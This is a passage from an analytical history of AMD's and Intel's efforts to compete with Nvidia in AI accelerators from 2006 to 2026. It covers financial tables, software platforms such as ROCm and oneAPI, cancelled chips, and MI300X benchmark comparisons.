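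Deep-learning researchers had already largely avoided the problem by keeping their networks' weights on the card, as Raina and his colleagues did in 2009. They needed a large GPU with fast memory. AMD's first full HSA chips, released in January 2014, read memory at about 34 gigabytes a second, while the GTX 580 of 2010 read it at 192. HSA did not cover AMD's separate graphics cards, and according to Smith, AMD was still working to extend it to them in late 2015.

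### Debt, losses and the choice of Zen

AMD was short of money for most of this period. The table shows its results in billions of dollars, with Nvidia's research spending for the financial year that ended about a month after AMD's.

| | AMD revenue | AMD net profit or loss | AMD research | Nvidia research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5.6 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2007 | 5.9 | −3.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
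| 2008 | 5.8 | −3.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 2009 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 2010 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 2011 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2012 | 5.4 | −1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 2013 | 5.3 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2014 | 5.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2015 | 4.0 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2016 | 4.3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

AMD paid $5.6 billion for ATI, of which it borrowed $2.5 billion, according to its *Form 10-K* (2009). AMD repaid that loan in 2007 but took on other debt, and its long-term debt and similar obligations rose from $1.8 billion at the end of 2005 to $5.7 billion at the end of 2007. In 2007 and 2008 it wrote off more than $3 billion of what it had paid for ATI. The write-offs used no cash, but interest on its debt used $367 million in 2007.

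AMD spent more on research than Nvidia until 2012, but it may still have been short of money for graphics. Most of its research budget went to processors, and until 2009 some went to its own factories. AMD did not publish a total for graphics research, but it reported that this spending rose by $189 million in 2007 because the year included twelve months of ATI's work instead of nine weeks. If spending ran at a steady rate, the full-year total was about $230 million, which was a third of Nvidia's research budget and less than AMD paid in interest.

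Much of AMD's profit over the next few years came from one-off gains. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle their legal disputes, and without that payment AMD would have made another large loss. AMD also moved its factories into a separate company, GlobalFoundries, which took on much of AMD's debt.

In the last quarter of 2012, the year of AlexNet, AMD lost $473 million (AMD, 2013). Its *Form 10-K* for 2012 shows that it cut graphics research by $60 million, or about a quarter if the budget was still near its 2008 level, and announced that it would cut 14% of its staff. It also agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $320 million to get out of buying chips it no longer wanted. In January 2013 the chief executive, Rory Read, said AMD was investing in "ultra low power client devices, semi-custom SoCs and dense servers" (Evertiq). (Semi-custom SoCs are chips such as those AMD designs for game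 consoles.) He did not mention GPU computing. AMD's *Form 10-Q* shows that total research spending fell by a further 13% in the first nine months of 2013.

AMD put much of what remained into Zen, a new processor design started in 2012 and first sold in 2017. Lisa Su, who succeeded Read in October 2014, kept it the priority. Processors and related chips had brought in $4.0 billion of AMD's $5.4 billion revenue in 2012, and they were losing ground. AMD's processors also run the same programs as Intel's, so a customer could switch to a better AMD processor without rewriting any software. But a laboratory with years of CUDA code would have had little use for a better AMD GPU.

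Zen succeeded. AMD has made a profit every year since 2018, and by 2022 it was spending $5 billion a year on research.

### The restart with ROCm

In November 2015 AMD (2015) announced the Boltzmann Initiative, a set of tools that extended its HSA work to separate graphics cards. The tools became ROCm. AMD released version 1.0 in April 2016 for high-performance computing, mostly scientific simulation, according to its *ROCm 10.0*.

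Version 1.3 of AMD's Radeon Open Compute Platform, released in November 2016, let developers write C++ for the processor and the GPU in a single program, call ready-made routines for matrix multiplication, and convert much of an existing CUDA program with a tool called HIP (CDRinfo, *AMD Radeon Open Compute Platform 1.3 Released At SC2016*, 2016). AMD demonstrated the conversion on Caffe, a deep-learning framework. The platform supported ordinary gaming cards, including the Radeon RX 460, 470 and 480. Support for OpenCL, which AMD had been recommending to developers for years, was still only planned.

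Smith had thought AMD would have "a fighting chance" for the first time in half a decade if it delivered on this plan. He was writing about scientific computing, but AMD had further to go in deep learning. Its library of neural-network operations, MIOpen, came out in 2017, three years after Nvidia's cuDNN. PyTorch did not offer a ready-to-install ROCm version until March 2021.

AMD's hardware had also fallen behind. The Radeon Instinct MI25, its leading data-centre card of 2017, could do 24.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about a fifth of what Nvidia's V100 of the same year could do with its tensor cores. AMD had no comparable matrix circuits until the MI100 of November 2020, so for more than three years better software could not have closed the gap.

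### Separate gaming chips, and Frontier

From 2019 AMD also split its GPU designs in two. The Radeon RX 5000 gaming cards used a new design, RDNA, while the MI100 and its successors used CDNA, which dropped the circuits for drawing images and added the matrix units. The split was sensible engineering because neither set of customers had to pay for circuits it did not use. But AMD's small software team now had to write kernels for two designs, and it put the data centre first. ROCm's matrix library did not work properly on the RX 5000 cards until 2024, nearly five years after they went on sale. Some owners of later Radeon cards got PyTorch running by changing settings and applying patches.

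Nvidia also sold different chips to gamers and data centres, but CUDA ran on all of them, and its gaming cards had tensor cores from 2018. A student could learn on a GeForce card and run the same code on a cluster. In 2024 Jack Huynh, the head of AMD's consumer chip business, said the company would reunite its gaming and data-centre designs, partly to make life easier for developers.

AMD's greatest success of the period was Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The US Department of Energy chose AMD for it in 2019, and it became the world's fastest in June 2022, using more than 37,000 of AMD's MI250X accelerators. The ranking measures speed in 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations often need and neural networks do not. Excluding matrix circuits, the MI250X's peak 64-bit speed was almost five times that of Nvidia's A100, but it was only about 23%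 faster in the 16-bit matrix arithmetic used to train neural networks.

A national laboratory can also put up with difficult software, because it runs a limited number of important programs and has specialists who can adapt each one over several years with help from AMD's engineers. An AI researcher who wants to try an idea this week has no such help, and AMD's tiny share of the chips named in AI papers suggests that few researchers used its chips.

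Scientists had trouble with the software too. Welch, Laughton and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications*, tested MI250X accelerators on LUMI, a similar machine in Finland, using molecular simulation software. They found that AMD's raw speed was comparable to Nvidia's and that the same performance cost about half as much. However, only four of the five main simulation programs supported ROCm, and one test run was numerically unstable. Each AMD driver worked only with ROCm versions up to two minor releases older or newer, so updating a program could mean updating the driver for the whole machine. The tests date from three years after Frontier's win and cover biology rather than AI, but AI programs use the same drivers and compilers.

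### Four explanations against the dates

A shortage of money fits the years from 2012 to 2016 best, when AMD was cutting graphics research just as deep learning took off and Nvidia was raising its own spending. It fits the start of the period less well, because AMD announced CTM three weeks after buying ATI, before the large losses. The most useful response to AlexNet would not have cost very much either. A team of 50 engineers writing neural-network kernels, at $250,000 a year each, would have taken less than 1% of AMD's research budget in 2012. In March of that year, AMD bought SeaMicro, a maker of dense servers, for $334 million, and it closed the business three years later.

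AMD's decision to put processors first explains more of the timing. It led AMD to work on combined chips, and then Zen occupied the company from 2012 to 2017, when it had its best chance to catch up. The decision was probably still right, because AMD might not have survived without Zen, and Zen's profits later paid for AI accelerators. But a small kernel team would not have endangered Zen. The focus on processors therefore helps explain why AMD did not match Nvidia's whole platform, but is a weaker explanation for why AMD did so little.

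AMD's reliance on open standards hurt it between 2009 and 2015, when researchers were choosing their tools. AMD changed course in 2015, which is good evidence that the policy had failed. With OpenCL, AMD had left the libraries to others and depended on a competitor to keep the standard viable. Openness itself was probably not the problem, since ROCm is also open source. The policy also doesn't explain the failure of CTM, which was AMD's own design and failed because it was too hard to use.

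AMD's poor support for consumer cards helps explain why it gained so few users from 2019 to 2022, but not why it missed the start of deep learning. The Stream kit, OpenCL and early ROCm all ran on Radeon gaming cards, though not always well. Support became a serious problem only in 2019, seven years after AlexNet.

None of the four quite covers the burden that AMD's frequent tool changes put on developers. A researcher who learned CUDA in 2007 could still use that knowledge, and much of the same code, in 2022. Someone who began with AMD in 2007 would have had to move from CTM to Brook, then to OpenCL, and then to ROCm. AMD's shortage of money made it harder to support any of these for long, but most of the changes were AMD's own decisions. Each change gave developers another reason to wait before relying on the next tool.

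## Intel's cancelled accelerators, 2006 to 2026

A shortage of money partly explains why AMD fell behind, but not why Intel did. In 2016 Intel spent $12.7 billion on research and development, about five times as much as AMD and Nvidia combined. Between 2006 and 2026 it designed or bought eight lines of accelerators. It cancelled three before they went on sale and ended others within a few years. Code tuned for one line was seldom much use on the next.

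### Larrabee's many small cores

Intel began Larrabee around 2006 as a graphics card for gamers. While Nvidia and ATI were making their graphics chips more programmable, Intel designed Larrabee with many simple general-purpose cores on one chip. Each core was an updated version of the early-1990s Pentium. It ran x86, the instruction set Intel's processors have used since 1978, plus new vector instructions that did the same operation on 16 numbers at once.

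Seiler, Carmean and colleagues described the design in *Larrabee* (2008) and compared two hypothetical chips of about the same size and power. One had two modern cores and could do 8 vector operations per clock cycle. The other had ten small cores and could do 160, although each small core ran ordinary code at most half as fast as a modern core.

Larrabee's appeal was that programmers already knew x86. They could keep their existing compilers and debuggers, and expect a recompiled C++ program to work. Its caches also kept memory consistent across cores automatically, whereas CUDA programmers had to move data into shared memory by hand.

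The drawback appeared first in graphics. An ordinary GPU has dedicated circuits for many steps of drawing an image, but Larrabee did most of those steps in software. Seiler and colleagues kept dedicated circuits for texture filtering because software would have taken 12 to 40 times as long. In their simulations, the game *Gears of War* needed about 25 cores running at 1 gigahertz to reach 60 frames a second. Intel expected the real chips to run at higher clock speeds, but competing cards were improving every year.

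In November 2009 Intel showed an overclocked Larrabee multiplying matrices at just over a trillion operations a second. Less than three weeks later it cancelled the graphics card, citing delays in hardware and software, and in May 2010 it confirmed that no later version would be sold as a GPU.

Pat Gelsinger ran the division developing Larrabee until he left Intel that September. In 2023 he said the company had killed a project that would have changed the shape of AI. The demonstration partly supports his claim, because Nvidia's GTX 280 managed fewer than 400 billion operations a second on the same task. But the GTX 280 reached students because gamers bought it, and few gamers would have bought a Larrabee that ran their games slowly.

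### The dispute over hundredfold speed-ups

By 2010 scientists were publishing papers in which a GPU ran their programs 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. Intel's researchers disputed this in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010). They tuned 14 highly parallel calculations for both a GTX 280 and a four-core Intel Core i7, and found the GPU only 2.5 times faster on average. The GPU's speed ranged from half the processor's to about 15 times the processor's, depending on the calculation. It was about four times faster on matrix multiplication and about three times faster on convolution.

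Lee and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had used badly tuned processor code. Fast code had to use every core and the vector instructions, and divide the data into blocks that fitted in the cache. Their criticism probably applies to the 70-fold speed-up that Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported in 2009, when they compared the same model of card with a dual-core processor.

Nvidia replied that a competitor had just declared its GPUs up to 14 times faster, and that the GTX 280 was already a generation old. Intel was mostly right about the hardware, but a fourfold gain on matrix multiplication was still worth having for the price of a gaming card. Few scientists could tune processor code as well as Intel's engineers, so the gap scientists saw was often much larger than 2.5 times.

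### Xeon Phi

Intel turned Larrabee into Xeon Phi, a product for supercomputers. The first commercial version went on sale in November 2012, within weeks of AlexNet's win. A typical card had 60 cores and could do a trillion 64-bit operations a second.

Existing code ran on the card after recompiling, but usually slowly. A program that used all 60 cores but no vector instructions could reach at most 1/16 of the card's peak 32-bit speed. A program that used only one core and no vector instructions could reach at most 1/960 of the peak, and each core was much slower than a core in an ordinary Intel server. To get good performance, a programmer had to divide the work among hundreds of threads, arrange the data for the vector units and manage the cache. Writing a CUDA kernel takes much the same work, so x86 compatibility saved less effort than a programmer might expect.

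Laboratories with specialists could do this. China's Tianhe-2, which used 48,000 Xeon Phi cards, was the world's fastest supercomputer from June 2013 until June 2016. The second generation, Knights Landing, followed in 2016 and could run as a server's main processor. It ran ordinary Xeon programs without recompiling, but its vector instructions differed from the first generation's, so code hand-tuned for the earlier chips needed more work.

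Intel promoted Knights Landing for deep learning and said that it trained neural networks 2.3 times faster than GPUs. Nvidia replied in August 2016 that Intel had used an 18-month-old version of the Caffe framework. Nvidia said that with a current version, the same four GPUs were 30% faster than four Knights Landing servers. If both companies' figures are right, software alone had made those GPUs about three times faster in 18 months.

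Intel then built Knights Mill specifically for neural networks. It appeared in late 2017 with a peak of under 30 trillion 16-bit operations a second, when Nvidia's V100 could do 125 trillion. The planned successor, Knights Hill, depended on Intel's 10-nanometre manufacturing process, which was years late. Intel cancelled Knights Hill in November 2017, although it was meant for Aurora, a supercomputer that Argonne National Laboratory had ordered for 2018. Demand was also weak. Intel announced the end of Knights Landing in 2018 and had closed the whole line by 2020. Its Xeon server processors still include the line's vector instructions.

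### Nervana

In August 2016 Intel bought Nervana Systems, a Californian start-up with about 50 employees, for about $408 million. Nervana was known for very fast neural-network kernels, which its engineers had written for Nvidia's GPUs. It was also designing its own chip, which left out everything neural networks did not need. Software, rather than an automatic cache, controlled what was stored in on-chip memory.

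The first design also used an unusual number format, Flexpoint. An ordinary floating-point number has its own exponent, which sets its scale. In Flexpoint, all the numbers in a matrix shared one exponent, so the chip could do most of its arithmetic with small, simple integer circuits. But the software had to predict how large the next results would be, and a wrong prediction could make those results inaccurate. Nervana's second design went back to a format with a separate exponent for each number.

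In November 2016 Intel promised a hundredfold increase in deep-learning performance by 2020. The first Nervana chip never went on general sale. Intel launched the second on 12 November 2019. Its training version could perform 119 trillion operations a second, slightly less than Nvidia's V100 two years earlier. Facebook and Baidu appeared at the launch as early customers. Five weeks later Intel announced it had bought Habana Labs, another maker of AI chips, and on 31 January 2020 it stopped work on Nervana's training chip. Intel had already abandoned Nervana's framework, neon. Parts of the nGraph compiler went into an Intel toolkit for inference.

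### Habana and the Gaudi chips

David Dahan and Ran Halutz founded the Israeli start-up Habana in 2016 with backing from the entrepreneur Avigdor Willenz. Intel bought it for $2 billion in December 2019. The Israeli business newspaper Calcalist reported in *How Intel ruined an Israeli startup it bought for $2B* that Intel had first tried to buy the networking company Mellanox but would not match Nvidia's price, and that it then turned to Habana because customers recommended it.

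Habana already had a working training chip, Gaudi, with two kinds of computing circuit. A large matrix engine does the matrix multiplications, and a set of programmable cores does everything else, such as the functions between layers. A compiler analyzes the whole model and divides the work between the two to keep both as busy as possible.

Gaudi also has ordinary Ethernet ports built into the chip. The latest version, Gaudi 3, has 24 ports that each carry 200 gigabits a second. In a server with eight chips, each chip uses three ports to connect to each of the other seven, and the remaining three lead out of the server. The customer therefore needs fewer network cards and no special switch inside the server. But any two chips can exchange only 75 gigabytes a second in each direction, while Nvidia's switches let two chips in an H100 server exchange 450.

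New techniques were harder to implement on Gaudi because developers could write kernels for the chip's programmable cores, but only Intel's compiler and libraries could control its matrix engine. In 2022 researchers published FlashAttention, a CUDA kernel that reduces memory traffic by combining matrix multiplications with other steps. Nvidia's customers could use it immediately, while Gaudi's customers had to wait for Intel to build an equivalent.

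Amazon announced in December 2020 that it would offer Gaudi in its cloud, and said the chip would provide up to 40% more training per dollar than its GPU servers. At the same conference, it announced its own training chip, Trainium, so Gaudi's first big customer would soon also be a competitor.

Gaudi 2, released in 2022, was a respectable chip held back by immature software. In the MLPerf benchmark of June 2023, 384 of the chips took 311 minutes to complete a portion of GPT-3's training. Five months later the same number took 154 minutes, because engineers had added support for 8-bit arithmetic. Intel priced a board with eight Gaudi 3 chips at $125,000, which it said was two thirds of the price of a comparable platform.

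In April 2024 Intel forecast more than $500 million of accelerator sales for the second half of that year. At Gaudi 3's list price, that would have been about 32,000 chips. In October Gelsinger, who had returned as chief executive in 2021, said Intel would miss the target. He blamed the changeover from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was not easy enough to use. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $115 billion in a fiscal year that roughly matched 2024.

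Calcalist reports that nearly all of Habana's founders, managers and engineers had left by 2024, most of them as soon as their four-year retention period ended. Former employees complained of slow decisions. One recalled that "a five-minute hallway conversation" at Habana became three meetings with dozens of people at Intel. They also said that another Intel division, led by former AMD executive Raja Koduri, was developing a competing GPU, and that division got most of the money for development and marketing.

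These accounts are anonymous and come from people with a reputation to protect. The timing also has a simpler explanation, because Willenz, the founders and the staff had received an estimated $1 billion between them and no longer had a financial reason to stay. But retention periods end after most acquisitions, and it is unusual for almost an entire hardware team to leave. Intel's announcements confirm the complaint about a competing GPU.

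### Ponte Vecchio and Falcon Shores

Intel hired Koduri in late 2017 to build a family of GPUs called Xe. One of the first data-centre designs, Arctic Sound, never reached the market. *Intel's long-lost data center prototype 'Arctic Sound' Xe-HP multi-tile GPU surfaces* (Nasir, 2026) describes a surviving sample with 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

In 2019 Intel announced the far more ambitious Ponte Vecchio as the new accelerator for Aurora, which was now due in 2021. It joined 47 pieces of silicon into one processor with over 100 billion transistors. This let Intel make each piece with the most suitable process, but every piece had to arrive on time and work with the rest. In July 2020 Intel said its 7-nanometre process was a year behind, and it turned to TSMC to make the main computing pieces. Intel expected to write off $300 million on its government supercomputing business in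 late 2021. Argonne finished installing Aurora in June 2023.

Ponte Vecchio went on general sale in January 2023. Its peak speed in 16-bit matrix arithmetic was not far below the H100's, but it had few users outside supercomputing. In March 2023 Intel cancelled its planned successor, Rialto Bridge, and delayed the chip after that, Falcon Shores, until 2025. A company considering a large purchase could therefore see that no successor would arrive for at least two years. Intel began to wind down sales of Ponte Vecchio in 2024.

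Intel meant Falcon Shores to end the competition between Gaudi and its GPUs. It first described the chip, in 2022, as x86 cores and a GPU in one package. In 2023 it dropped the x86 cores and said the chip would combine its GPU design with technology from Gaudi. On 30 January 2025 Intel announced that it would use Falcon Shores only for internal testing. It told Calcalist that the decision followed customer feedback and that it would apply the lessons to its next chip, Jaguar Shores, which it plans to sell as part of a rack-scale system.

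### Four kinds of software at once

AMD's programming tools replaced one another. Several of Intel's were on offer at the same time.

| Line | On sale | Main way to program it | What happened to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larrabee | Never | C++ with its own vector instructions | Became the basis for Xeon Phi |
| Xeon Phi | 2012 to about 2018 | Standard x86 tools, with new vector instructions in 2016 | Second set of instructions survives in Xeon |
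| Nervana | Late 2019 | neon, then nGraph | Abandoned, apart from pieces of nGraph |
| Gaudi | Since 2019 | SynapseAI, Habana's compiler and libraries | Still supported, with no direct successor |
| Ponte Vecchio | 2023 to 2024 | oneAPI | Continues on newer Intel GPUs |
| Falcon Shores | Never | oneAPI with Gaudi's libraries | Unreleased |

Intel recognised early that Nvidia gained an advantage from running CUDA on everything it sold. In December 2018 Intel responded by announcing oneAPI, a single set of languages, libraries and tools for all its processors and accelerators. It was built around the open language SYCL and included a tool for converting CUDA programs. A year later Intel bought Habana, whose chips used separate software called SynapseAI. For the next five years, the AI accelerator that Intel promoted most to customers was not part of oneAPI.

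The split mattered most to developers who wrote their own kernels. A kernel written for Gaudi's programmable cores processed wide vectors one after another and left matrix multiplication to the compiler. A kernel written for Ponte Vecchio divided the work among thousands of threads and could use the matrix circuits directly. Developers moving from one Intel chip to the other had to rewrite their kernels from scratch, much as they did when moving from Nvidia to either of them.

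The duplication also slowed Intel down, because engineers had to add each new kind of model to two sets of libraries and test it on both. Standard PyTorch first included built-in support for Ponte Vecchio in July 2024, when Intel was already winding the chip down. That work was still useful for Intel's later GPUs, but it came too late to help sell Ponte Vecchio.

Cancellations hurt even customers whose chips kept working. A company that buys a cluster expects to use it for several years and then move its software to the next model. Gaudi 3 buyers in 2024 could expect Falcon Shores to run their PyTorch code. By February 2025, their chip had no successor on sale or close to release, and any tuning they had done for Gaudi had lost much of its future value.

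### The $25 billion forecast

When Intel announced the Habana purchase in December 2019, it estimated that the whole market for AI chips would be worth $25 billion by 2024, including about $10 billion for data centres. Calcalist instead describes the $25 billion as what Intel itself expected to earn from AI processors. By Intel's count, its AI-related revenue in 2019 was about $3.5 billion. Most of that came from Xeon processors that customers used for AI.

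The market turned out far larger than Intel had forecast. Nvidia's data-centre sales, although they include networking, were more than eleven times Intel's forecast for data centres. Intel's sales of Gaudi came to less than 2% of the $25 billion. The low forecast may help explain how Intel divided its money, since $2 billion for Habana and a second GPU programme looked like a serious commitment in a $10 billion market.

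### Intel's position in late 2026

*Intel resets its AI accelerator roadmap* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Gaudi 3 is still on sale and that Jaguar Shores remains Intel's longer-term GPU. *Intel shows no signs of leaving the GPU business* (Zuhair) describes progress on Jaguar Shores as uncertain. In February 2026, Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive since March 2025, said that Intel would make GPUs and would compete and cooperate with other GPU suppliers (Constellation Insights, *Intel to make GPUs; CEO Tan riffs on AI adoption*, 2026).

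The new product closest to release is an inference chip code-named Crescent Island. Intel renamed it the GPU D-series in October 2026 and planned to send samples to customers in the second half of the year. It does 1.3 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, uses 350 watts and fits in an ordinary air-cooled server. It has up to 480 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, a cheaper kind of memory used in laptops and phones, instead of high-bandwidth memory. Intel's own card has only 160 gigabytes, but partners can build cards with more, according to *Crescent Island*, a presentation by two of Intel's chip architects (Mohan and Jiang, 2026).

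This memory delivers only 1.5 trillion bytes a second, which is the card's weak point. Intel says a single card can hold a model with 300 billion weights. At one byte per weight, reading them all takes 0.2 seconds, so one user would get at most five tokens a second. Many current models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and one that used 20 billion could reach 75 tokens a second. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* compares the card with Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, each of which does 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about 13 times as many as Intel's card does, though Rubin uses much more power.

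In the roofline model, the D-series has to do about 870 operations for each byte it reads before arithmetic becomes the limit. It is therefore much better suited to prefill (processing the prompt) than to decode (generating the answer). At a supercomputing conference in November 2026, Intel and the start-up SambaNova divided the work this way, with Intel's GPUs handling prefill and SambaNova's SN50 chips handling decode (Peddie, 2026, *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*).

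Intel had tried to buy SambaNova for about $1.6 billion, but the talks failed, according to 董's Chinese-language article *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍*, which cites The Information. Intel invested instead and held about 9% by June 2026. Tan is also SambaNova's executive chairman, so he has an interest on both sides of any deal. In July investors valued the start-up at $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup SambaNova valued at $11B in $1B funding round*). Buying it would now cost Intel several times what it paid for Habana. A partnership keeps SambaNova's engineers outside Intel's management, which may be an advantage given what happened at Habana, but it also means that Intel relies on another company's technology for decode.

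Intel is earning money from the AI boom in other ways. Revenue from its data-centre and AI business rose 78% to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Xinhua, 2026, *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct*). Most of that growth appears to come from Xeon processors, which manage the work of accelerators and run the programs that AI agents use. Intel is building a custom Xeon that connects directly to Nvidia's GPUs (Mujtaba, *Intel NVIDIA are building a custom Xeon CPU with NVLink tech*). It also sells advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). In November, Intel announced it would work with Microsoft on packaging and Xeon processors for Microsoft's cloud (Intel, 2026).

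### Why Intel's money did not help

Intel's attachment to x86 explains the first ten years fairly well. It shaped Larrabee, Xeon Phi and, later, the original plan for Falcon Shores. Intel had no serious non-x86 accelerator until 2016, and by then researchers had been using CUDA for deep learning for years. But Nervana's and Habana's chips also did not succeed, even though they did not use x86 cores for their calculations.

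Intel's manufacturing delays did the most harm to its supercomputer chips, contributing to the cancellation of Knights Hill and holding up Ponte Vecchio. They cannot explain Intel's problems with Nervana or Gaudi, because TSMC made those chips.

Intel's handling of acquisitions matters most for the period from 2016 to 2024, when the market was growing fastest. Backing two platforms splits developers and software engineers between them, and leads customers to think at least one will probably be discontinued. Intel could easily afford both Habana and a GPU programme, and backing both was a reasonable way to guard against one design failing. But it would have done better to choose one by about 2020 and put all its resources behind it, even if it chose the slightly worse one.

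Changes of leadership made it harder for Intel to stick with any one accelerator. The company has had five permanent chief executives since 2006. It cancelled Larrabee's graphics card three months after Gelsinger first left, and withdrew Falcon Shores two months after he left again. It bought Nervana under one chief executive and dropped it under the next. Each cancellation had a sensible reason at the time, usually that the chip was late or slower than Nvidia's. Nvidia also had weak years with CUDA, but its founder stayed in charge and kept funding it.

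Intel's success in processors probably contributed to several of these problems. In 2016 its data-centre division made an operating profit of $7.5 billion on sales of $17.2 billion. Nvidia's data-centre sales for about the same year were $0.8 billion. Even if Intel had taken all of Nvidia's data-centre business, the division would have grown by only 5%, so a shortage of Xeon processors was a more urgent problem than a weak accelerator.

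That is still true in 2026. In the July *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (Tan and Zinsner, 2026), Tan listed Intel's three most important assets as its x86 processors, its packaging and its factories, and neither he nor Zinsner mentioned Crescent Island or Jaguar Shores. In October, Tan called supplying more Xeons an "immediate priority", according to *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (Martin, 2026).

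## AMD's attempt to catch up, 2023 to 2026

AMD's first serious challenge to Nvidia in AI was the MI300X, launched in December 2023. It had 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, compared with 80 on Nvidia's H100, and could read 5.3 trillion bytes a second, compared with 3.35 trillion. Its peak speed was 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a third more than the H100's 989 trillion. Llama 3 70B, which is too large for one H100, fitted on a single MI300X. The MI300X was also cheaper, and customers usually connected it with ordinary Ethernet equipment, which cost much less than Nvidia's.

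Sales were still disappointing. During 2024 AMD raised its forecast for the year's data-centre GPU sales from $4 billion to $5 billion, but investors had hoped for $6 billion to $8 billion. Microsoft, an early customer, skipped the next two generations of AMD's GPUs. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) blame unreliable memory and poor software.

### Five months of tests

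The research firm SemiAnalysis ran the most detailed public tests of the MI300X. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) spent five months comparing the chip with the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, for *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*.

They began by timing matrix multiplications, mostly in sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-weight Llama model. They cleared the chip's cache between runs, so that no run could reuse data from the previous one, and took the median time. In 16-bit arithmetic, both Nvidia chips reached about 720 trillion operations a second, or 73% of their peak. The MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its peak. In 8-bit arithmetic, it was about 22% slower than the H100.

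The researchers then trained four language models on single servers: a small GPT, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and a four-layer piece of Llama 3 70B. With AMD's public software, the MI300X was slower than both Nvidia chips on every model, in the worst cases by a factor of more than 2.5. Shortly before publication, AMD supplied an unfinished version of its software that took about five hours to build. With that version, the MI300X was faster than both Nvidia chips on the two Llama models in 16-bit training, but still slower than the H100 on the other two models.

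The comparison favored AMD in some ways. Nvidia's results came from software that anyone could download, with one Nvidia engineer on call, while several teams at AMD spent months fixing the bugs SemiAnalysis found. SemiAnalysis also gave the MI300X larger batches of training examples, which raises measured speed but can make a model need more examples to learn the same amount.

SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry and publicly advises AMD's executives, so it has an interest in showing that its advice was needed and that it worked. But it published its test code, and its matrix results are simple enough for others to check.

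### Where the missing speed went

A chip's peak speed is calculated from its specifications rather than measured. The MI300X has 304 compute units, each able to do 2,048 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and a top clock speed of 2.1 billion cycles a second. Multiplying these gives 1,307 trillion operations a second. The chip would reach that speed only if every unit were busy in every cycle while the clock ran at full speed.

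No chip can sustain this for long. Heavy arithmetic uses so much power that the chip has to slow its clock, and SemiAnalysis describes AI chips as always limited by power. The power limit affects Nvidia too, and is probably part of why the H100 reached only 73%.

Much of AMD's additional loss was in software. PyTorch has two common ways to request a matrix multiplication, and for months the one most people used relied on an older AMD library that AMD had not optimised for the MI300X. Even the newer library often chose the wrong kernel for a given matrix size. Users could have the software time the alternatives and pick the fastest, but this took an hour or two and they had to repeat it after small changes to their code. Nvidia's library usually picked a good kernel straight away.

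Better kernels could not fix the slow connections between chips. In an eight-chip MI300X server, a separate link joins each pair of chips and carries 64 gigabytes a second. AMD's advertised 448 gigabytes a second is the total over a chip's seven links. A model split between two MI300Xs could therefore use only about a seventh of the 450 gigabytes a second that Nvidia's switches provide between two H100s. With 32 chips spread over several servers, MI300Xs exchanged training adjustments at half the speed of H100s on InfiniBand.

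### Results from other benchmarks

The MI300X looks better in MLPerf, the industry benchmark. Companies prepare their own entries under common rules, so the results show what a maker's best engineers can achieve. In AMD's first entry, in 2024, one MI300X produced 2,530.7 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, according to The Next Platform's *The First AI Benchmarks Pitting AMD Against Nvidia*. Eight of them came within about 3% of a server with eight H100s. That was respectable, but AMD needed chips with a third more peak speed and well over 50% more memory bandwidth to achieve it.

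AMD has generally done better in tests of inference than in tests of training, because inference benefits more from its chips' large, fast memory. After six months of work, Chen, Patel and colleagues found in *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark* (2025) that the better chip depended on the task. SemiAnalysis later set up InferenceMAX (now InferenceX), an open benchmark that it reruns as software improves. It reported that when the benchmark launched in late 2025, AMD led on some models and response speeds and Nvidia on others.

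AMD's next chips often arrived at a bad time. The MI325X came out at about the same time as Nvidia's next-generation B200 and attracted little interest. The MI355X, launched in June 2025, matched the B200 on paper, but many customers were by then comparing it with Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and AMD could still closely link only eight chips. AMD called the MI355X's first MLPerf results preliminary because it had launched the chip only six weeks before the deadline. In a later round, AMD passed a million tokens a second with the MI355X, according to Digital Terminal's *AMD Instinct MI355X Achieves Over 1M Tokens/Sec in MLPerf 6.0 AI Benchmark*. Reaching that total took several machines working together, so it is better evidence that AMD's software could scale than of each chip's speed.

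### Changes to the software from 2025

Lisa Su contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of the December 2024 article and went through its findings with her engineers the next day. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *AMD 2.0* that over the next four months AMD set up a developer relations team, planned a cloud service where outside programmers could try its chips, and rented about 8,000 MI300-series GPUs for its own engineers. It also began testing PyTorch automatically on the MI300X.

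Automated testing matters because hundreds of people change PyTorch every month, and most of them have Nvidia chips. Before 2025, PyTorch's test machines included no MI300X. Somebody could break AMD's version without noticing, and AMD might hear of it months later from a customer. With the new tests, developers could see such a failure soon after the change. AMD was still behind in April 2025, when it passed 77% of one difficult set of compiler tests and Nvidia passed more than 90%.

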